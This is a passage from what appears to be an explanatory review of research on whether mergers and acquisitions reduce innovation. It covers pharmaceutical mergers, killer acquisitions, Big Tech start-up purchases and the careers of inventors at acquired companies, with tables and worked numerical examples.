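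The losses were uneven. Lefouili and Madio report that patenting had fallen by the third year and fell further in the fourth, mostly in markets where companies had been patenting heavily before. The decline also came from technology fields in which both merging companies already held patents. Ornaghi likewise found that R&D and patents fell more when the two companies' patent portfolios were more similar. Once Ornaghi had accounted for technology, overlap between the drugs the companies already sold explained little.

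This fits the theory fairly well, because a buyer gains most from cutting research when the two laboratories work on the same things. But it also fits an innocent explanation, which is that those laboratories have the most duplication to remove.

### Would the cuts have happened anyway?

Danzon and colleagues (2007) disagree with both of these studies. They found that merging had no significant effect on R&D growth after adjusting for how likely each company was to merge. Among their 383 companies, the large ones that merged typically did so because important patents were about to expire and they had too little in development to fill the gap. Many of the small ones sold because they were in financial trouble.

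In reply, Ornaghi questions the timing of Danzon and colleagues' measurements, which cover growth from the first year after the merger to the second, and from the second to the third. This let them include more companies, because they needed only the acquirer's accounts, but it left out the merger year and the year after. Ornaghi finds it hard to believe that managers would wait two years before cutting duplicated research.

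That criticism is fair, but it can't explain the disagreement. In Ornaghi's own results, the two years that Danzon and colleagues left out account for about 9 of the 22.5 points of lost R&D growth. The other 13.6 points were lost in the years they measured, and they found no significant effect there.

The choice of companies and years probably matters more. Ornaghi looked only at mergers between large companies, whereas Danzon and colleagues included hundreds of smaller ones. Their data also ended in 2001, so they could follow a merger for three years only if it had taken place by 1998. Fourteen of Ornaghi's 27 mergers took place after 1998, including most of the very largest. And a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that mergers had no effect.

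Selection remains the harder issue, because companies that merge may already differ from those that don't. Ornaghi compared them in the year before the deal and found that they were similar in most respects. Acquirers spent 13.4% of sales on R&D and targets 13.9%, compared with 13.0% at other companies, and patents per dollar were not significantly different. But the typical acquirer had about four times the stock market value of a typical company in the comparison group. Ornaghi then controlled for the ratio of market value to sales, reasoning that investors would already have marked down a company with poor prospects. With this control, the estimated losses of R&D growth increased to between 5 and 10 percentage points a year.

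Investors can't see everything, though, and Ornaghi concedes part of the argument. Patent expiry often leads to mergers, so Ornaghi says we can't blame the merger for the merged companies' lower sales and smaller workforce. Ornaghi thinks research is different because nobody can predict its results well. But a research budget depends on what a company can afford and on what its scientists might discover. If expiring patents were going to reduce sales by 14% even without a merger, managers would probably have trimmed the research budget too.

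R&D ended up 20% lower, but how much of that the merger explains depends on whether sales would have fallen without it. If the whole 14% shortfall in sales would have happened anyway, and R&D would have fallen in step with sales, the merger explains only a further drop of roughly 7%. It explains the full 20% if none of the shortfall would have happened anyway. The evidence for the 7% is also weaker, because the fall in R&D relative to sales was only marginally significant.

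A similar problem may affect the finding that rivals cut research. Drug companies may merge more often in fields of medicine that are running out of good ideas. Patenting would then decline at the merged company and its rivals compared with companies in healthier fields, even if the merger had no effect. Haucap and colleagues matched companies on their past records, which helps if the field began to decline before the merger but not if it began later.

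Ornaghi's evidence on rivals has the same weakness. Among patents that existed before the mergers, those that both merging companies had built on received about 13% fewer citations after the deal than other patents, allowing for how often others had cited them before. Ornaghi takes this as a sign that competitors gave up on fields where the merged company had become too strong, but they may also have left because the fields had become less promising.

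Large drug mergers probably do reduce research spending, but by less than the simple comparisons suggest. Companies that were healthy before merging provide a better test, but few healthy large drug companies have chosen to merge. Results for small companies are more mixed. Danzon and colleagues found that small companies tended to reduce R&D after merging, but those with the strongest reasons to merge increased it substantially compared with the average small company. That would make sense if they had been short of money and the merger provided it.

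### Studies that find more research

Grabowski and Kyle (2008) found that pharmaceutical acquisitions had positive long-run effects. Haucap and Stiebale point out that these gains came from relatively small companies, which is consistent with Danzon and colleagues' findings on small companies that needed to merge.

Bennato and colleagues (2021) found that R&D rose when mergers cut the number of hard disk makers from five to three. They had almost no unmerged disk makers left for comparison, so they used makers of flash memory. Their method, matrix completion, treats the data as a table of companies and years. The missing cells are what the merged companies would have done had they not merged, and the method fills them in from patterns in the rest of the table. But flash memory was replacing hard disks in many computers at the time, so disk makers might have raised their R&D to compete with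 it even without a merger.

Another study of the industry makes the result less surprising. Igami and Uetake (2020) built a model of hard disk makers from 1996 to 2016 and estimated how the incentive to innovate changed with the number of companies. The incentive rose steeply as the number went from one to two or three, and much more slowly beyond that. A fall from five companies to three would therefore reduce innovation relatively little, while a further fall to two or one could reduce it a lot.

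Igami and colleagues (2025) found a less regular pattern among makers of liquid crystal displays. They simulated 4,803 possible mergers, assuming no cost savings. About a third of the mergers that left at least two companies raised the incentive to invest, as did about 95% of those that left only one. Almost all of the simulated mergers still reduced total welfare. These are predictions from a model rather than observations of merged companies, but they are a reason to distrust any simple rule about the number of competitors.

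Genakos and colleagues (2018) studied mobile operators in developed countries from 2002 to 2014 and estimated that an average merger from four operators to three raises investment per operator by 19.3% and customers' bills by 16.3%. This is investment in networks and equipment, not R&D. Total investment can still fall because there are fewer operators. If four operators each invest 100, they spend 400 together, but three that each invest 119 spend about 358. Each of the three would have to invest a third more to keep the total unchanged. Lefouili and Madio, whose survey grew partly out of research financed by the French operator Orange, note that the effect on total investment was inconclusive.

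The best results concern small or private companies. ITIF, a Washington think tank, summarises a study by Farida and colleagues (2026) of 1,153 matched pairs of acquisitions. In each pair, one listed company bought a private company and a similar listed company bought another listed one. After buying a private company, acquirers had 15.3% more patents than those that bought a listed one, with 8.3% more citations and 12.9% higher patent value. ITIF says this is because private companies tend to be inventive and listed ones are better at bringing inventions to market.

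ITIF suggests that this may weaken the case against acquisitions by large companies. It may, but the study compares purchases of private companies with purchases of listed ones, and doesn't compare either with no acquisition. If buying a listed company reduced patents by 20%, from 100 to 80, a result 15.3% better would be about 92, still fewer than the original 100. ITIF allows for this when it writes that innovation after private purchases increases more "or decreases less".

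A study of drug launches also found a favourable result. Motaz Al-Chanati and five colleagues, all at the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research, argue in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* that R&D budgets and patents are not what matters most directly to patients. They therefore measured whether projects ended in a drug launch and whether the drug was novel. Both were considerably more likely with a merger or acquisition. To see why, they compared buyers of small companies' projects. The projects reached the market more often when the buyer was a large company than when it was another small one, which suggests that large buyers supply money and experience that the projects had lacked.

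This is plausible, and a study of R&D budgets would miss it. But a large company can usually outbid a small one for the most promising projects, which would produce the same difference even if the buyer added nothing. Also, a drug that a buyer launches three years after the purchase was discovered well before the purchase, so launches are evidence about development but only weak evidence about whether the combined company still looks for new drugs.

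The largest claim for mergers comes from a study by NERA, another economic consultancy, paid for by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. NERA combined official counts of mergers by industry with data on each industry's R&D and patent applications, for a period that included 2008 to 2020. In R&D-intensive industries, each merger was associated with $299 million to $436 million more R&D across the industry over three to four years. NERA extrapolates this to between $9.27 billion and $13.52 billion more R&D a year, along with 1,430 to 3,035 more patent applications.

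The weakness is that the data cover whole industries rather than the companies that merged. An industry with good prospects attracts both takeovers and research money. NERA tried to deal with this by testing for Granger causality, and found that past mergers and past R&D together predicted R&D better than past R&D alone. But if companies can do a deal in months and need years to expand a laboratory, a boom will produce the mergers first and the R&D afterwards. Past mergers will then help to predict R&D even though the boom caused both.

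The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. Szücs notes that in 2010 companies had to notify the FTC of deals above about $60 million. Many notified deals are far larger, but it is hard to see how an average one could itself cause $299 million or more of new research. NERA's conclusion could still be true, and NERA is right that there is little other research on whole industries, but its estimate is weak evidence about what happens to R&D at a company that merges.

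A study's funding doesn't settle whether it is right, and critics of mergers have sponsors too. Haucap and Stiebale wrote their review for the European Commission and concluded that the vast majority of studies of completed horizontal mergers found large negative effects. That is a fair summary of the company-level studies, but it leaves out much of the evidence on purchases of small companies, because many of those purchases are not horizontal.

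### Less spending or less waste?

Ornaghi's study and that of Haucap and colleagues both found that patents fell by a larger percentage than research spending after the large drug mergers. If the merged companies had only cut duplicated work, spending would have fallen but patents would have stayed about the same.

Ornaghi also counted only the merged companies' patents in the top 40% by number of citations. Over the four years these fell by about 43%, almost exactly as much as patents in general, so the missing patents were not all duplicates or minor filings.

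Ornaghi and Cassi warn against concluding that research became less efficient as well as smaller, because R&D spending includes everything from basic science to clinical trials, while patents come mostly from the early work. For example, a drug company might spend 30 on discovering compounds and 70 on testing them in patients. If it cuts discovery to 20 after a merger and leaves the trials alone, total R&D falls by 10%. Patents fall by a third if they depend only on discovery and are proportional to spending on it. The remaining chemists are as productive as before, but in the published figures patents fall by more than three times the percentage that spending does.

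In Ornaghi's data, patents per dollar of R&D fell in most years, but the total change was not statistically significant, so the result is inconclusive. Because company accounts rarely separate spending on discovery from spending on trials, Ornaghi and Cassi studied the careers of individual inventors instead.

Companies often promise that a merger will let their scientists combine what they know. Ornaghi looked for signs of this in patents that acquirers obtained within five years of a merger. Those that built only on the target's earlier patents received about 40% fewer citations than patents that built on neither company's work, and those that built only on the acquirer's received about 22% fewer. Patents that drew on both companies' work should have done best if the merger had brought useful knowledge together. They did no better than average, and Ornaghi concludes that there were no such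 gains. But the estimate for these patents is too imprecise to rule out gains, since it is compatible with anything from a third as many citations as other patents to three times as many.

Avoided waste explains at most part of the decline in research after the large drug mergers. Well-cited patents fell by about 40%, which is too much to attribute to shared facilities and cancelled duplicate projects, though some of the fall may reflect the poor prospects that led the companies to merge. After the hard disk mergers, by contrast, the companies spent more on research and obtained fewer but better-cited patents.

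The table below sets the main results side by side. The percentages for drug mergers are those that later reviews give.

| Study | Deals and period | Compared with | R&D spending | Patents or other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desyllas and Hughes | 2,624 US high-technology acquisitions | Matched companies | Fell relative to sales, then rose | Little change in R&D productivity |
| Szücs | 265 acquirers and 133 targets, 1990–2009 | Matched companies | Fell at targets; at acquirers, fell relative to sales | Not measured |
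| Stiebale and Szücs | Rivals in 194 European mergers, 1999–2007 | Matched companies | Rivals' investment fell after two years | Rivals' innovation fell |
| Ornaghi | 27 large drug mergers, 1988–2004 | Other large drug companies | Down 5–10% | Down 10–20%, or more than 25% |
| Haucap and colleagues | 65 drug mergers, 1991–2007 | Matched companies that no merger affected | Down about 20% | Down 30% to over 40% |
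| Danzon and colleagues | 383 drug and biotechnology companies, 1988–2001 | Companies equally likely to merge | No significant difference in growth | – |
| Bennato and colleagues | Two hard disk mergers, 2012 | Makers of flash memory | Rose | Fewer patents, more citations for each |
| Farida and colleagues | 1,153 pairs of acquisitions | Purchases of listed companies | – | 15.3% more patents when the target was private |
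| *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* | Drug projects | Projects without a deal, or with a small buyer | – | Launches more likely |
| NERA | US industries, including 2008–2020 | No company-level comparison | $299–436 million more per merger, industry-wide | 1,430–3,035 more patent applications a year |

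## How often does a buyer acquire a project in order to stop it?

The history of a single deal can sometimes show whether a buyer wanted a particular project to end, which company totals for spending and patents can't. In the early 2000s the American drug company Questcor had a monopoly with Acthar, a hormone drug for rare and serious conditions such as infantile spasms. A few years later, work began to bring Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, to the US market. Questcor bought the US development rights to Synacthen in 2013 but did not develop it. The FTC argued in a complaint that the company had "thwarted a nascent challenge to its Acthar monopoly".

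Cunningham, Ederer and Ma begin *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) with this case and try to estimate how many others are like it. Since most drugs fail no matter who owns them, the researchers first work out when a buyer would gain from stopping a project, then check whether acquired projects stop more often in those circumstances.

### When shelving a drug pays

In their model, a start-up has one unfinished drug, and an established company already sells a competing one. The established company decides whether to buy the start-up. Whoever then owns the unfinished drug decides whether to pay for the rest of its development, which may fail. An owner who stops can still sell what is left, such as the patents, for a small sum.

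Suppose the profits look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Start-up stays independent | Established company owns both drugs |
|---|---|---|
| New drug fails | Company 200, start-up 0 | 200 |
| New drug succeeds | Company 110, start-up 120 | 250 |

If the new drug succeeded, it would earn the start-up 120 but the established company only 50, because it would take sales from the company's old drug. Suppose finishing the drug costs 40 and works half the time, and an abandoned project's remaining assets sell for 5. The start-up expects 0.5 × 120 − 40 = 20 from continuing, which is more than the 5 from stopping, so it continues. The established company would expect 0.5 × 50 − 40 = −15, so it would stop and take the 5.

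The company would buy the start-up to protect its own profit. If it doesn't buy, there is an even chance that this profit will drop from 200 to 110, an expected loss of 45. Buying the start-up prevents that loss and brings in the 5, so the purchase is worth 50 to the company. The start-up should accept anything above 20, so the company can gain up to 30 from the purchase even though it will never finish the drug.

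More generally, write Δ for what success adds to an owner's profit, ρ for the chance of success, k for the cost of finishing and L for the value of the leftovers, with the subscript a for the acquirer and e for the start-up (the entrepreneur). The acquirer stops a project that the start-up would have finished when

ρₐΔₐ − L < k ≤ ρₑΔₑ − L.

In the example, this covers any finishing cost above 20 and up to 55. Either owner would finish a cheaper project, and neither would finish a more expensive one.

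Large drug companies often say that they are better than start-ups at getting a drug through trials. Even if they are, that may not save the project. If the established company's chance of success were 0.8 instead of 0.5, its expected gain would only equal the 40 it has to spend, so it would still do better to sell the leftovers. It would finish the drug only if its chance of success were at least 0.9.

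The motive disappears if the two drugs don't compete, because success then adds the full 120 whoever owns the new drug. It is weaker when many similar drugs are already on sale, because the new drug takes sales from all of them and only a small part of the loss falls on the buyer. It is also weaker when the patent on the buyer's old drug is about to expire, because cheap generic copies will soon take most of that drug's profit anyway.

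When several companies sell competing drugs, all of them benefit if one buys a newcomer's project and stops it, so each would rather another company paid. Cunningham and colleagues show that a purchase still becomes more likely as the number of possible buyers grows. If the possible buyers are equally good at development, the one whose drug is most similar to the newcomer's buys the project.

### The fate of 16,000 drug projects

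To test this, Cunningham and colleagues used a commercial database that follows drugs from early research to launch, even when they change owners. Their main sample has 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. A wider sample of 35,712 projects, which adds those with no recorded activity after they started, gave similar results.

An acquired project counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same disease in the same way. For example, two drugs for high blood pressure overlap if both block calcium channels, but not if one works through a different mechanism. The definition is deliberately narrow because two drugs for one disease may suit different patients or work well together. About 22% of the projects were acquired, and nearly a quarter of those overlapped with a drug the buyer already had.

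Companies rarely announce that they have given up on a drug. Only 14% of the projects had a reported termination, although earlier research implies that more than 80% of drugs fail. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recorded whether each project showed any sign of development in a given year, such as a new patent application or a trial registration. They compared overlapping acquired projects with acquired projects that didn't overlap and with projects that nobody acquired, before and after the deals. In the strictest version, they also compared each drug with its own earlier record.

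After an acquisition, overlapping projects showed activity in 13.4% of years, compared with 17.5% for projects without overlap. The rate for overlapping projects was about 4 percentage points, or 23.4%, lower. Before the deals, activity in the two groups had followed similar trends.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the lower rate came from buyers stopping work on these drugs, not slowing it. When they left out projects with no activity after the deal, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Overlapping projects were 14.9 percentage points more likely than non-overlapping ones to show no further activity, though most projects in both groups showed none (the base rate was 71%).

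The details also fit the theory. The drop was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs on sale, where overlapping projects were 36% less likely to show activity than other acquired projects. In more crowded markets, the effect was small and not statistically significant. Buyers whose own patents had less than five years left were less likely to stop an overlapping drug, though this result comes from a small sample and changes with the choice of controls. Companies were almost four times as likely to buy a project that overlapped with their own as one that did not.

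Projects without overlap also did somewhat worse after a purchase, at 17.5% compared with 19.9% for projects in general. Some of these may be competitors that the narrow definition missed. When Cunningham and colleagues separated out drugs that treat the same disease through a different mechanism, the remaining acquired projects did not do significantly worse than unacquired ones. The Cornerstone Research study had a more favourable result, with drugs more likely to reach the market after a deal, but it counted launches rather than yearly activity.

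### From a lower rate to a number of deals

To turn the gap into a number of killer acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues assume that overlapping purchases are a mixture. In some, the buyer wants only to stop the project, so the chance of further development is zero. In the rest, the buyer treats the project like any other purchase and develops it at the usual 17.5%. If ν is the share of killer acquisitions in the mixture, then

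13.4% = ν × 0 + (1 − ν) × 17.5%,

which gives ν = 23.4%. Overlapping projects make up 22.7% of acquired projects, so killer acquisitions are 23.4% × 22.7% = 5.3% of the total. With 856 acquisitions a year, that is about 46. Other assumptions give other numbers:

| Method | Share of overlapping purchases | Share of all purchases | Number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other overlapping projects develop at 17.5%, like acquired projects without overlap | 23.4% | 5.3% | 46 |
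| Other overlapping projects develop at 19.9%, the general rate | 32.7% | 7.4% | 63 |
| Count only the extra projects that never showed activity again | 14.9% | 3.4% | 29 |

Cunningham and colleagues call these estimates conservative. The true share is higher if some buyers who intend to stop a project continue it for a year or two first, or if overlap otherwise makes development easier. But the calculation also attributes the whole gap to purchases made in order to stop a project, so it overstates the share if buyers stop overlapping projects more often for other reasons.

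The effect on the industry is modest. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 13 more projects would have continued each year, an increase of roughly 4%, if overlapping projects had stayed independent and developed at the general rate. For comparison, they cite an estimate that the Orphan Drug Act, a costly US programme of tax breaks and longer market protection for rare-disease drugs, led to about 25 more clinical trials a year.

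### Deals just below the reporting limit

The prices of the deals give some evidence of intention. US law requires companies to notify the authorities before they complete a large acquisition. Deals worth less than $200 million, a limit that a 2000 amendment ties to yearly changes in gross national product, were usually exempt if the company for sale had very small sales and assets, as most drug start-ups do. Among deals priced within 5% of the limit, Cunningham and colleagues found that purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below it, while other purchases did not.

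A company that means to develop a drug may also want to avoid a review, which takes time and could end with an order to sell one of the two drugs. The clustering alone therefore shows only that these buyers preferred not to attract attention. The drugs' outcomes are stronger evidence that some buyers meant to stop the projects. Among deals just below the limit, 1.8% led to a launch and 94.6% to a discontinued project, compared with 9.1% and 83.3% just above it. A slightly cheaper drug should be only slightly worse, and Cunningham and colleagues found no comparable gap when they repeated the comparison around an arbitrary price of $150 million. Such a narrow price band probably contains few deals, however, so the percentages are less reliable than the main result.

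### Were the projects simply bad?

The evidence fairly well rules out the explanation that buyers were picking up failing companies cheaply for whatever they still owned. The overlapping projects weren't slowing down before the purchase, and buyers paid about as much for them as for other projects, at least where the price was public.

A harder possibility to exclude is that the buyer discovers only after the purchase that the drug is poor. A company already working on the same mechanism may recognise this sooner than other buyers would. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably argue that such a company is unlikely to buy a bad drug by mistake, but the same knowledge could help it abandon one faster. Still, expertise doesn't depend on how many competitors a drug has or when a patent expires, so it can't easily explain why the cancellations were concentrated where the buyer had most to lose.

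Cunningham and colleagues' findings do not support the explanation that buyers wanted the technology or the people rather than the drug. The buyers' own drugs were no more similar in chemical structure to the acquired drugs in the five years after a deal than in the five years before it, and buyers did not cite the acquired patents more often. Only 22% of the target companies' inventors went to work for the buyer, and those who did produced fewer patents than before. The evidence on people is weaker than the evidence on chemistry because nobody could link individual inventors to cancelled drugs.

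The remaining possibility is that buyers choose sensibly among several projects, as when a company buys five drugs and keeps the best two. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by looking only at start-ups with a single drug, and found a larger effect. Those buyers weren't choosing among the start-up's projects, but they may have been choosing between its drug and one of their own. A company with two similar drugs in development might drop the weaker one to save money rather than to protect a monopoly. Patients lose a second attempt at a treatment either way, and the single-drug result doesn't show which reason the buyer had.

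The study gives good evidence that buyers stop developing overlapping drugs more often than other drugs, and that protecting an existing product is part of the reason. The 5.3–7.4% figure is a reasonable estimate of how often overlap leads to an extra cancellation, but it is less certain as an estimate of how often a company bought a drug intending to stop its development.

### Start-ups bought by technology companies

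Large technology companies frequently buy start-ups. De Barsy and Gautier (2024), in *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation*, quote Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, saying in 2019 that Apple bought a company every two to three weeks on average. They also cite three studies of technology and software acquisitions, which found that buyers discontinued between 50% and 60% of the products or apps they had acquired.

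We can't tell from these figures how many were killer acquisitions. A buyer may close an app and put its best feature into a larger product, and many start-ups close without being bought. There is also no public record that tracks software projects from one owner to the next, as there is for drugs. *‘Killer Acquisitions’ Reexamined*, a critical review from the International Center for Law & Economics, calls the support for concern about digital start-ups meagre and ambiguous, which seems right as far as direct evidence of suppression is concerned.

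*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about technology companies than the earlier drug study, which Ederer also co-wrote. It covers 1,190 start-up purchases by Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It sorts patents into 1,289 narrow fields of technology and examines what happened in a field after one of the eight companies bought a start-up that held patents there.

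Patenting was already growing quickly in these fields before the eight companies made their first purchase there. Afterwards it grew faster than in matched fields only where the companies kept buying. There was no significant change where they bought only once, and after their last purchase in a field, patenting grew no faster than in the matched fields. As Ederer and colleagues acknowledge, the buyers seem to have followed growth rather than caused it.

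This is evidence against the idea that such purchases routinely shut down whole fields, but we can learn little from it about individual projects. An affected field had about 256 patent applications in a typical year, while the start-ups that held any patents had between 4 and 21 each on average, depending on the buyer. If a buyer closed one of these start-ups, the field's total would hardly change. Most of the start-ups had no patents, so we can't use patent data to find out what happened to their work.

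Ederer and colleagues also followed the patents. After a purchase, an acquired patent received about 1.1 more citations a year than comparable patents, while the average patent in these fields received 0.8. Most of the increase came from companies other than the buyer, so other inventors kept building on the technology. Ederer and colleagues conclude that most of these purchases serve to combine complementary strengths rather than to suppress a competitor.

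The citations don't fully support that conclusion. On average, only 45% of a start-up's employees were still with the buyer three years after the deal, and citations rose less where more of them had stayed. Ederer and colleagues suggest that people who leave take their knowledge to other companies, which then cite the old patents. But the same pattern would appear if the buyer closed the project and its engineers left. Other companies would still be using the knowledge, which matters a good deal for innovation in general, even though the project had ended.

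To see what buyers do with a technology, De Barsy and Gautier tracked 541 patents that came with start-ups bought by Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft up to 2014, and counted how often the buyer's later patents cited them. The buyer's citations rose by more than 50% after the purchase, allowing for the age of the patent and for general trends, but began to fall back after a year and a half. Other companies' citations went on rising for another year, which suggests that the buyers didn't lose interest simply because the technology had matured.

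The early rise came mainly from technologies outside the buyer's main fields, and the later decline mainly from those inside them. De Barsy and Gautier think the companies may buy start-ups in new fields to expand, and start-ups in their own fields partly to remove a threat. The theory of killer acquisitions predicts something like this. This is weak evidence, though, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in any single quarter.

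De Barsy and Gautier's sample also leaves out the most suspicious cases, because it includes a patent only if the buyer cited it at least once during the four years around the deal. Patents on technology that a company bought and never used are therefore missing, so the early boost may be an overestimate for acquired technology in general.

*Being acquired and innovation* (Alezra and Berquier, 2024) is the largest of these studies and gives the least favourable result. Alezra and Berquier matched about 140,000 acquisitions in all industries, though mostly of technology companies, with patents from around the world. They estimate that a company's patent output falls by 27.2% after another company buys it, or by 23.4% once they allow for companies that close. The resemblance to the figure for drugs is a coincidence. Acquired companies were also 10.3 percentage points more likely to stop patenting.

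Some of that fall may only be a change in the name on the patents, since engineers who move to the buyer will probably file their next ones as its employees. Alezra and Berquier accept that the buyer or the rest of the industry could make up for the loss. They also adjust for closures only roughly. When they had no closing date for an acquired company, they assumed it closed on the day of the deal unless later patents showed otherwise.

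These results conflict less than they appear to, because other companies can cite a start-up's old patents more often while the start-up itself produces fewer new ones. One would expect both if buyers often absorb a start-up, use some of its technology for a while and let the rest lapse. *Slack Acquisitions*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, uses its title to describe purchases after which the technology withers from underuse rather than by design. It cites OECD evidence that acquired start-ups can produce fewer patents after a deal, and that the buyer does not necessarily innovate more. Neglect and deliberate closure may end the same way for the people working on a project, but only deliberate closure requires that the project threatened one of the buyer's products.

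### Does the hope of a sale create more research?

Defenders of these purchases point out that many founders start companies hoping to sell them, which economists call innovation for buyout. If competition authorities made such sales harder, fewer people might begin the research. Alezra and Berquier found that companies that were later acquired patented more in their early years than companies that never were. This fits the argument, but it would also be true if buyers chose the more inventive companies.

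Cunningham and colleagues note that the argument works only if the founder gets a share of the buyer's gain. In the drug example, the unfinished drug was worth 20 to the start-up and 50 to the established company. Suppose it costs 30 to bring the drug to that stage. A founder who expects to sell for 20 won't start the project, but one who expects to split the difference and sell for 35 will. The established company then shelves the drug, so the prospect of a sale has led to 30 worth of research that produces nothing for patients.

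The benefit therefore has to come from buyers who use what they buy, as many evidently do. De Barsy and Gautier report that Fons-Rosen and colleagues, in a 2021 version of their study, compared patents from acquired start-ups with patents from similar independent ones and found that citations rose by 22% on average after a purchase. If only 5–7% of purchases are killer acquisitions, most of the encouragement to founders comes from ordinary deals, and blocking only the killer acquisitions would preserve most of it. De Barsy and Gautier also describe a study of software start-ups by Eisfeld (2023), which similarly found that a stricter merger policy in general would reduce the number of new companies, but that blocking only purchases that strengthen a dominant company might increase it.

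The hope of a sale also affects what founders work on. If the best price comes from a company with a product to protect, founders have a reason to develop something similar. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could lead to more drugs that resemble existing ones and fewer that are really new.

The prospect of being bought by a digital platform may even discourage founders. A new social network or messaging service needs early users, who have to make the effort to switch. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) argue in *Kill Zone* that people have less reason to switch early if they expect the dominant platform to buy the newcomer. The newcomer then attracts fewer users, is worth less, and may not be worth funding. The three economists found support for this in how venture capitalists invested after major purchases by Facebook and Google.

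Other evidence on funding is mixed. According to de Barsy and Gautier, Gugler and colleagues (2023) found that purchases by the five largest technology companies reduced venture capital funding, while Prado and Bauer (2022) found that these purchases increased it for several quarters. So it is unclear whether the possibility of selling to a large platform increases total research. The argument that it does is probably stronger in pharmaceuticals, where a new drug doesn't depend on early users the way a social network does.

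### When the buyer stops its own project

In a reverse killer acquisition, the buyer keeps the start-up's project and stops its own. Suppose a large company and a start-up are developing similar products, and the large company would need to spend another 40 to finish its own. If the start-up's version is better or closer to completion, the large company may buy the start-up and save the 40. De Barsy and Gautier, who cite a discussion of the idea by Caffarra and colleagues (2020), describe the risk as losing the large company's "organic innovation", meaning what it would have developed itself.

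When a buyer drops its own project after acquiring a start-up's, customers lose one of two competing products, just as they do when the buyer shelves the start-up's version. As in any merger that removes duplicate research, the savings may outweigh that loss if the two projects were nearly identical. But the large company might have entered the market with its own product, in which case the purchase removes a potential competitor before anyone knew about it.

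None of the studies above was designed to find such cases. Cunningham and colleagues tracked the acquired drug, so their main test would count a purchase as harmless if the buyer finished that drug and dropped its own. The evidence from technology companies is only suggestive. De Barsy and Gautier suspect that some of the patents a buyer files shortly after a deal come from its own earlier attempt to build a substitute, because research takes time to lead to a patent filing. If so, the fall in citations after a year and a half may partly reflect the end of the buyer's project rather than the start-up's.

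## What happens to the scientists of an acquired company?

A buyer that keeps every project it acquires can still end up with less research, because much of a laboratory's knowledge exists only in the heads of its staff. After Glaxo took over Wellcome in the 1990s, it closed Wellcome's main British laboratory, which employed about 1,500 scientists and other staff. In a ProMarket article, Ornaghi and Cassi cite industry observers who thought the merged company lost more researchers than it had expected.

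Studies of inventors distinguish departure, which means moving to another organisation, from exit, which means producing no more patents. The distinction matters because the buyer loses the scientist either way, but the public loses much less if the scientist continues doing research elsewhere.

### Following careers through patents

Ornaghi and Cassi studied 513 outright acquisitions of drug companies from 1988 to 2015. European patent applications name the inventors and the company that applied, so a person's applications over the years show roughly where they worked. Ornaghi and Cassi count an inventor as having stayed if their next patent belongs to the same company or its acquirer, and as having left if it belongs to anyone else.

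This only works if one knows who owned each company in every year. An inventor who patented with Pharmacia in 1998 and with Pfizer in 2003 had not changed jobs, because Pfizer had bought Pharmacia in between. Ornaghi and Cassi rebuilt these ownership histories and found their method fairly accurate when they checked a sample of careers against LinkedIn. They had to leave out everyone with patents in only one year, which left 311,358 inventors, about a quarter of the original group.

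Exit is harder to define, since every inventor has a last patent. Ornaghi and Cassi checked whether each inventor was still patenting five years after their first patent, and whether another company had bought the inventor's employer within two years after their last patent. For inventors who were still active, they picked a comparable date at random and checked whether the employer was acquired after it. They then repeated the analysis with longer periods.

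Inventors at acquired companies were 7.6–17.5 percentage points more likely to stop patenting than similar inventors elsewhere. Those who did patent again were 12.2–18.9 points more likely to have moved to another organisation. Before any adjustment, 27% of inventors at acquired companies had moved, compared with 14% at other companies, so about half of those who moved would probably have moved anyway. Inventors stopped patenting at similar rates after deals above and below €5 billion. In the earlier study of killer acquisitions, only 22% of the target companies' inventors went to work for the buyer, which Ornaghi and Cassi consider improbably low.

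They don't claim that the acquisitions caused the departures, because they can see where someone works only when that person files a patent. Suppose an inventor files a patent at company A in 2000, company B buys A in 2002, and the inventor files at company C in 2004. The inventor may have left A before or after the deal.

Long gaps between patents probably also make Ornaghi and Cassi's departure figures somewhat too high. A long gap is more likely than a short one to include an acquisition, and it gives the inventor more time to change jobs, so departures would look more common around acquisitions even if the deals had no effect. Ornaghi and Cassi adjust for the inventor's experience, record and field and for the company's size, but not for the length of the gap.

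### Did the weakest scientists go?

If buyers had let only their least productive people go, exits should have risen among inventors with few patents and hardly at all among the best.

Acquisitions raised exits most among the most productive inventors. Inventors in the top fifth by recent patents are normally about 18 percentage points less likely to exit than their colleagues. In Ornaghi and Cassi's main estimates, an acquisition raised their chance of exit by about 30 points, compared with about 9 for other inventors, which left the top fifth slightly more likely to exit than everyone else. The effect is weaker in some versions that use other time periods, but even the weakest shows the usual gap shrinking by almost three-quarters.

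*The Human Capital Reallocation of M&A*, by the finance researcher Luxi Wang, reached a similar conclusion for a range of industries. It examined 803 deals between 1984 and 2014 and found that an inventor's past productivity did not predict whether the inventor stayed with the merged company. According to Wang's later summary, staying depended on how well the inventor's skills fitted the combined company's technology.

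This is good evidence that acquirers don't simply dismiss the weakest scientists, but they could still be choosing deliberately on other grounds. A buyer that cancels a project may dismiss everyone who worked on it, including people with excellent records, and patents reflect past work rather than the value of a current project.

We also can't tell from patents what people did after they exited. They may have retired, become managers, moved from discovering drugs to running clinical trials, or spent ten years on a project that failed. *Talent-Consolidating Mergers* (He and Xue, 2026), which used US employment records, found that the earnings of inventors at acquired companies jumped in the first year after a merger because they were cashing in their shares. If the most productive inventors held the most shares, some of them may have stopped working because they could afford to.

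In the ProMarket article, Ornaghi and Cassi call these deals "manslaughter acquisitions", in contrast to killer acquisitions, implying that nobody intended to end the research. In their paper, they take no position on whether the losses came from deliberate cuts or a badly managed merger. That caution is warranted, because scientists whose project the buyer deliberately cancelled would look the same in patent records as scientists who gave up in frustration.

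### How much do they produce afterwards?

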